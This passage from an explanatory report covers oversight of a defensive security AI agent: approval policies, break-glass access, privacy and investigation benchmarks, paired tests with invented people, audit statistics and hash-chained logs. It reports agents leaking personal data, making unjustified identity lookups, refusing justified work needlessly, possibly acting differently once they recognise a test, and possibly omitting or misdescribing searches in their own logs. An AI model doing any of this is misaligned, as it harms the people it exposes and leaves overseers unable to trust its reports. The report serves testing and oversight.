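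The number of requests matters too. If an agent handled 60 incidents a day and asked five questions about each, someone would have 300 requests to read, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. Many would be false alarms, and an analyst halfway through a night shift could not take as long over them as the researchers who tested AgentSpec could over the flagged programs. OpenAI's October 2025 edition also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may teach them to confirm everything.

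AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) suggests treating human attention as a limited resource. Agents would take reversible actions without asking, and people could undo them or read about the more important ones later. Agents would follow rules for low-stakes irreversible actions and immediately refer only high-stakes irreversible actions to a person. This is a design firm's untested opinion, but it is a sensible way to divide the work. In the illustrative policy, the agent routinely asks only about reports to the police.

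The request should show the approver the full message, the evidence and the most plausible innocent explanation. If nobody answers, the software should treat that as a refusal, because waiting until morning to send a police report usually does little harm. The approver shouldn't be the analyst who has spent all night trying to identify the attacker.

### When a rule blocks urgent work

Software enforcement adds almost no delay, since AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds. Defenders object, though, that strict rules slow them down when they have the least time. The Hugging Face intruder spread within hours, and an agent that waited an hour for permission would defend poorly. The illustrative policy does let the agent block an address at once.

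The objection is stronger when something happens that nobody considered when writing the policy. Suppose the attacker posts the stolen passwords on a public website at three in the morning. The agent needs to open the page to find out which customers are in danger, but the site isn't on its list of allowed sites, so the software blocks the call. A policy that denies everything it doesn't mention will sometimes block a necessary action, however carefully someone wrote it.

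Many hospitals handle a similar problem with patient records by letting a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency and explain why afterwards, known as "break-glass" access. The on-call analyst could likewise give the agent access to that one website for an hour and record the reason. Someone who wasn't on the shift would review the decision the next working day. The agent could request emergency access but never grant it to itself.

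Emergency access shouldn't let the agent name a suspect, publish anything or enter someone else's system. Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over whatever the current task allows. A company could make these three prohibitions fixed rules, so that an analyst under pressure couldn't switch them off.

People may start using emergency access for convenience. If analysts use it to open the same kind of website every week, the company should replace the emergency procedure for those sites with a narrow exception. For example, the agent could be allowed to read a page that contains passwords stolen from the company's customers, but not the profile of whoever posted them. A threat to someone's life needs its own exception that lets the on-call analyst phone the police immediately and tell the security manager afterwards.

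## Auditing whether an agent kept to the limits

A company that has written limits for its agent still has to check whether the agent keeps to them. Before use, it can test the agent on cases where the testers know the right answer, including rare and dangerous situations they create. It can also review what the agent did in real incidents, including things no tester thought of.

### What current benchmarks score

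Investigation benchmarks score an agent on what it finds out. ExCyTIn-Bench, by Wu and colleagues, has 589 test questions built from eight simulated attacks. An agent scores 1 for the right answer and gets partial credit if it finds only some of the steps leading there. In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 0.368. SC Media later reported 56.2% for GPT-5. The top score in the paper's 2026 conference version is 0.606, which an online summary of the paper attributes to Claude Opus 4.5. These are all older models, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

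Results depend heavily on the task. CTI-REALM, which Microsoft describes as extending work like ExCyTIn-Bench, tests whether agents can research a threat and build a way to detect it. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports results for 26 models. GLM-5.3-flash scored highest at 0.74, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks, in which agents must hunt for threats without a specific question to answer. No model passed, and the best model met the required standard on only 5 of 13 attack tactics.

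The more than 50 scenarios in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) include harmless activity as well as attacks, because a good investigator also has to recognize when nothing is wrong. But *DiagChain* (2026) points out that benchmarks in this field still mainly score answers, reports and reconstructed attack chains. An agent that reached the right answer would therefore lose no points for reading a bystander's profile along the way.

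Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its actions. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 cases built from the five parameters of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. In one case, an agent has read its user's calendar, which mentions lunch with a recruiter, and must write an email to the user's manager. Another model then checks whether the email reveals the lunch. GPT-4 did well when asked whether such sharing was acceptable, but it leaked information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

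In *AgentCIScope*, the newest study, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks in working copies of email, calendar and other office programs. The agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. Rates in everyday use should be lower, because the team kept only tasks that had already made a trial agent leak.

Claude Opus 5 leaked personal information in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so a company has to test the whole agent, not just the model. The agents leaked credit card numbers much less often (17.1% on average) than personal preferences (84.7%). The hobbies and old usernames that identify a suspect seem more like preferences than card numbers, so agents may leak them often too.

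Two other benchmarks found that more helpful agents tend to be less careful about privacy. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents collect, which tests data minimization more directly than measuring what they disclose. The team defined the least data needed to complete the task in each of 1,182 cases. Ten models, none newer than 2025, took sensitive data beyond that minimum in 7% to 52% of cases, and models that completed more tasks generally exceeded it more often. An agent that refuses every task collects nothing, so the team also calculated the rate among completed tasks only. In *CI-Work* (2026), workplace agents broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and leaks were more common when agents passed on more of the necessary information.

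The benchmark by Ko and colleagues comes closest to testing identity lookups. They found that telling an agent not to identify people works, but can lower task success. During ordinary analysis, the instruction cut the rate at which Claude 4.5 linked records to people from 77% to 7%. When the user asked for a specific person, it cut the rate from 98% to 3%, but task success also fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's task success fell by only about five percentage points. The benchmark counts every link as a failure, so it can't show whether an agent would make a properly approved lookup.

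None of these benchmarks scores both investigation and privacy in the same case, so a company that wants to measure them together has to build its own test.

### A test with invented people

Testing an agent on real people would create the kind of files that the limits should prevent. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) instead provides 100,000 invented adults with consistent families, employers, addresses and life histories. Two of them may share a surname and a home, so auditors can easily test whether an agent confuses them. Their email addresses end in a domain reserved for examples, so no message can reach a real inbox.

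Their names can still match those of real people. An automated screen flagged 342 possible matches with people listed in Wikidata, and Selvam and Ghosh had no way to check for people who aren't well known. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to the real internet during the test.

Testers can build a small closed web with its own search engine and pages about invented people, such as a profile, an old forum post and a code repository for each person. The search engine records every query, and the web server records every page the agent opens. The company's staff and customer directories should also record every lookup. Each page contains a made-up detail that appears nowhere else. If that detail turns up in the agent's report, the testers know which page it came from, even if a sub-agent fetched the page.

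A model can't recognize an invented person from memory, so every name it gives must come from the test material. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the company has to test separately whether the model names real authors from memory.

The cases should come in pairs. Both cases in a pair use the same logs and people, and differ only in the fact that decides whether the agent may look someone up.

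| Situation | Identification is justified | Identification is not justified |
|---|---|---|
| A staff account uploaded the attack script | Two key holders have approved giving the owner's name to the manager | Only one has answered |
| The script contains an email address | It belongs to a customer, whom the company needs to warn | It belongs to nobody the company knows |
| Stolen passwords appear on a website | An analyst has allowed the agent an hour to match them to customers | The hour is over |

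The company can then calculate two rates:

overreach = unjustified cases with a lookup / all unjustified cases

needless refusal = justified cases without a lookup / all justified cases

An agent that never looks anyone up makes no unjustified identifications but misses every justified one, so a single average score would hide the problem. A pilot study by Selvam and Ghosh shows how much a model's results on the two can differ. Three models had to decide whether a customer was the same person as someone named in an alert, and could pass the case to a human. In 160 cases without enough evidence, Kimi K2.6 declared a match 38.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 7.5% of the time. But in 40 cases where the records had gaps but still settled the question, GPT-5.4 passed 80% to a human and Kimi K2.6 passed none. With complete evidence, all three models were right at least 95% of the time, so a test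 using only those cases would have missed the difference.

Testers should also count blocked attempts separately. If an agent tries 50 forbidden lookups and the software blocks them all, nobody is harmed, but the agent will probably get through the first gap in the rules.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent makes no unjustified lookup in 300 independent trials. If its true rate of overreach is v, the chance of a clean result in n trials is:

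(1 − v)ⁿ

If the violation rate v is 1% and the audit checks n = 300 cases, the chance of finding no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit is approximately 3/n.

If an agent handles 60 incidents a day and 1% involve an unjustified lookup, that is about four unjustified lookups a week. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no violations. A single violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

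The trials also have to be independent. If the company runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, it effectively has only 30 trials and the limit is close to 10%. Repeats are still useful, because an agent may behave well once by luck. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. The company should repeat its scenarios but base the calculation on the number of different scenarios. It also needs a separate set of justified cases to measure how often the agent refuses needlessly.

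### When the agent knows it is a test

The calculation applies only to live incidents that resemble the tests, and the agent may be able to tell tests from live incidents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did best in its family.

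The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and a finding that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such mentions had little effect on behaviour. A company should assume that its test may underestimate overreach, but not that the agent is only pretending to behave.

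Auditors can count how often a model mentions being tested, but the results are hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just show it less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

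*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, between the rate of such remarks in safety tests and the rate in real use. It finds the rates similar, except in tests of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A defensive agent's owner could make the same comparison. The owner could also replay old incidents, replacing the real people with invented ones, or add a few invented cases to the live alert queue. Someone on duty would need to know which cases are invented, so that those cases don't delay the response to a real attack.

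Software rules are less of a concern, because they block a forbidden search whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. The uncertainty is mostly about what the rules can't catch, such as a suspect's name in a free-text summary.

### What the log has to contain

To review real incidents, a company needs a record of every lookup the agent made or attempted. The software that checks the agent's tool calls should write this record, since the agent could leave out a search or describe it misleadingly. For the username in the attack script, an entry might look like this:

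| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The username, sent to a listed security source | Whether the agent used a permitted source |
| Reason | Find related attacks | Whether the later use fits the reason |
| Rule applied | Username rule, version 4: allow | Whether the software chose the right rule |
| Approval | None needed | Whether the right person approved, if the rule required it |
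| Result | Two earlier attacks, no personal details | Whether the agent collected too much |
| Recipients | Security team | Whom to contact if the result is wrong |
| Deletion | Due in 30 days | Whether someone actually deleted the data |

The software should record the time of each step and write down the reason for a search before running it, so that nobody can fit the reason to the result. If a person approved the request, the entry should include the text they saw and how long they took, since an approval after two seconds suggests they didn't read the text.

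A company usually can't publish a full transcript the way the Cline investigator did, because its logs are full of customers' data. It needs another way to show outsiders that nobody has rewritten the logs.

### Chained hashes

Changing even one character of a text changes its hash, or fingerprint. In a chained log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

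hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose someone edits entry 40 in a log of 100 entries to hide a search. Entry 40 no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint, entry 41 stops matching, and so on to the end. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all 61 fingerprints and leave no sign of the change. To expose such a change, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor can't use it to read the log, but a rewritten log won't match it.

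A matching fingerprint shows only that the log hasn't changed since the auditor received that fingerprint. The entries may have been false when they were written, and someone could still rewrite the latest ones before the next hourly copy. The software may also have run searches without recording them. To find these, a reviewer has to compare the log with a separate record, such as the firewall's list of outgoing connections or the search provider's bill.

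Removing a name from an entry in a chained log would break the chain, so the company can keep personal details in a separate store and put only their fingerprint in the log. The fingerprint is calculated from the details and a long random value. When the deletion date comes, the company deletes the details and the random value, which leaves the chain intact. The random value prevents the guessing that makes plain hashed usernames unsafe.

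### Automated checks and human reviewers

Software can check every entry for missing approvals, overdue deletions and recipients who aren't on the list. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a more ambitious tool that compares an agent's behaviour with a written privacy policy while the agent works. Several language models first read the policy and vote on what it allows for each type of data, including how and why the agent may collect it, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. If four models are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, a rule that three of them accept has about a 94% chance of being correct. Real models often make the same mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealization.

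Another program then detects names, email addresses and similar details in the agent's messages and tool calls, and AudAgent checks each one against the policy. AudAgent is good at showing where data went but much weaker at checking why the agent used it, because it treats data as relevant to a task if the data turns up again later in that task. If the agent found a suspect's name and then searched for it, the name would count as relevant, even though an auditor of a defensive agent would want to catch that search. AudAgent also measures retention by how long data keeps reappearing, so it could miss a profile that sits unused in a folder for a year.

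Human reviewers therefore have to judge purpose. They should read every use of emergency access, every blocked identity lookup and every report that names someone, plus a random sample of the remaining entries. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves, because the security team might leave out embarrassing cases. If 300 randomly chosen entries contain no violation, the same calculation as before gives an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate, assuming the reviewers would recognize a violation.

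The reviewer shouldn't belong to the security team or work for the agent's vendor. A large company could give the job to its data protection officer, and a small one could pay an outside auditor for a few days a year. The reviewer also needs the power to suspend the agent's search tools, because otherwise a manager who wants quick results can ignore the reviewer.

### Correcting a wrong name

People whom an agent has wrongly named usually don't know it, so a company can't rely on complaints to find the agent's mistakes. When a reviewer finds that the evidence for a name is too weak, the company should withdraw the name immediately, without requiring the person to prove their innocence.

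Next, the company has to contact everyone who received the name. The GDPR generally requires this when a company corrects or deletes personal data, unless it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The recipients field in the log makes these people fairly easy to identify. Each recipient should confirm that they have corrected their copy and told anyone they passed it to. If the name went to the police, the company should phone them the same day, before officers visit the person's home.

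The company also needs to search elsewhere for traces of the mistake, such as the leftover test account in the Cline agent's list of indicators of compromise. If it published the accusation, it should publish the correction in the same place and at least as prominently.

The person should normally get a plain explanation of what happened and who received their name, with contact details for someone who can answer questions. If the police ask the company to wait because an investigation is ongoing, the company should set a date to ask again whether it can tell the person. The testers should turn the mistake into a new pair of test cases with invented people, to check whether the next version of the agent repeats it.

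### The log is also a file on people

A log with all these fields shows whom the company suspected, why, and what it found out about them, so it is more sensitive than the scattered records it came from. An intruder could also use it to learn what the defenders know. And since it records every approval, the company can use it to monitor the analysts, which is another reason for a works council to help set the rules.

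With the pseudonyms described earlier, reviewers can do most of their work using codes such as K41, and open the separate store of names only when a case requires it. The store should record everyone who opens it.

Deciding when to delete a wrong name is harder, because immediate deletion protects the person but the company may need the name to correct copies elsewhere. If the name never left the agent's files, the company can delete it at once and keep a coded entry recording that a search produced a name and that someone deleted it. If other people received the name, the company should restrict access to it until they have all confirmed the correction, and then delete it. Some will never answer, so the company also needs a final deletion date.
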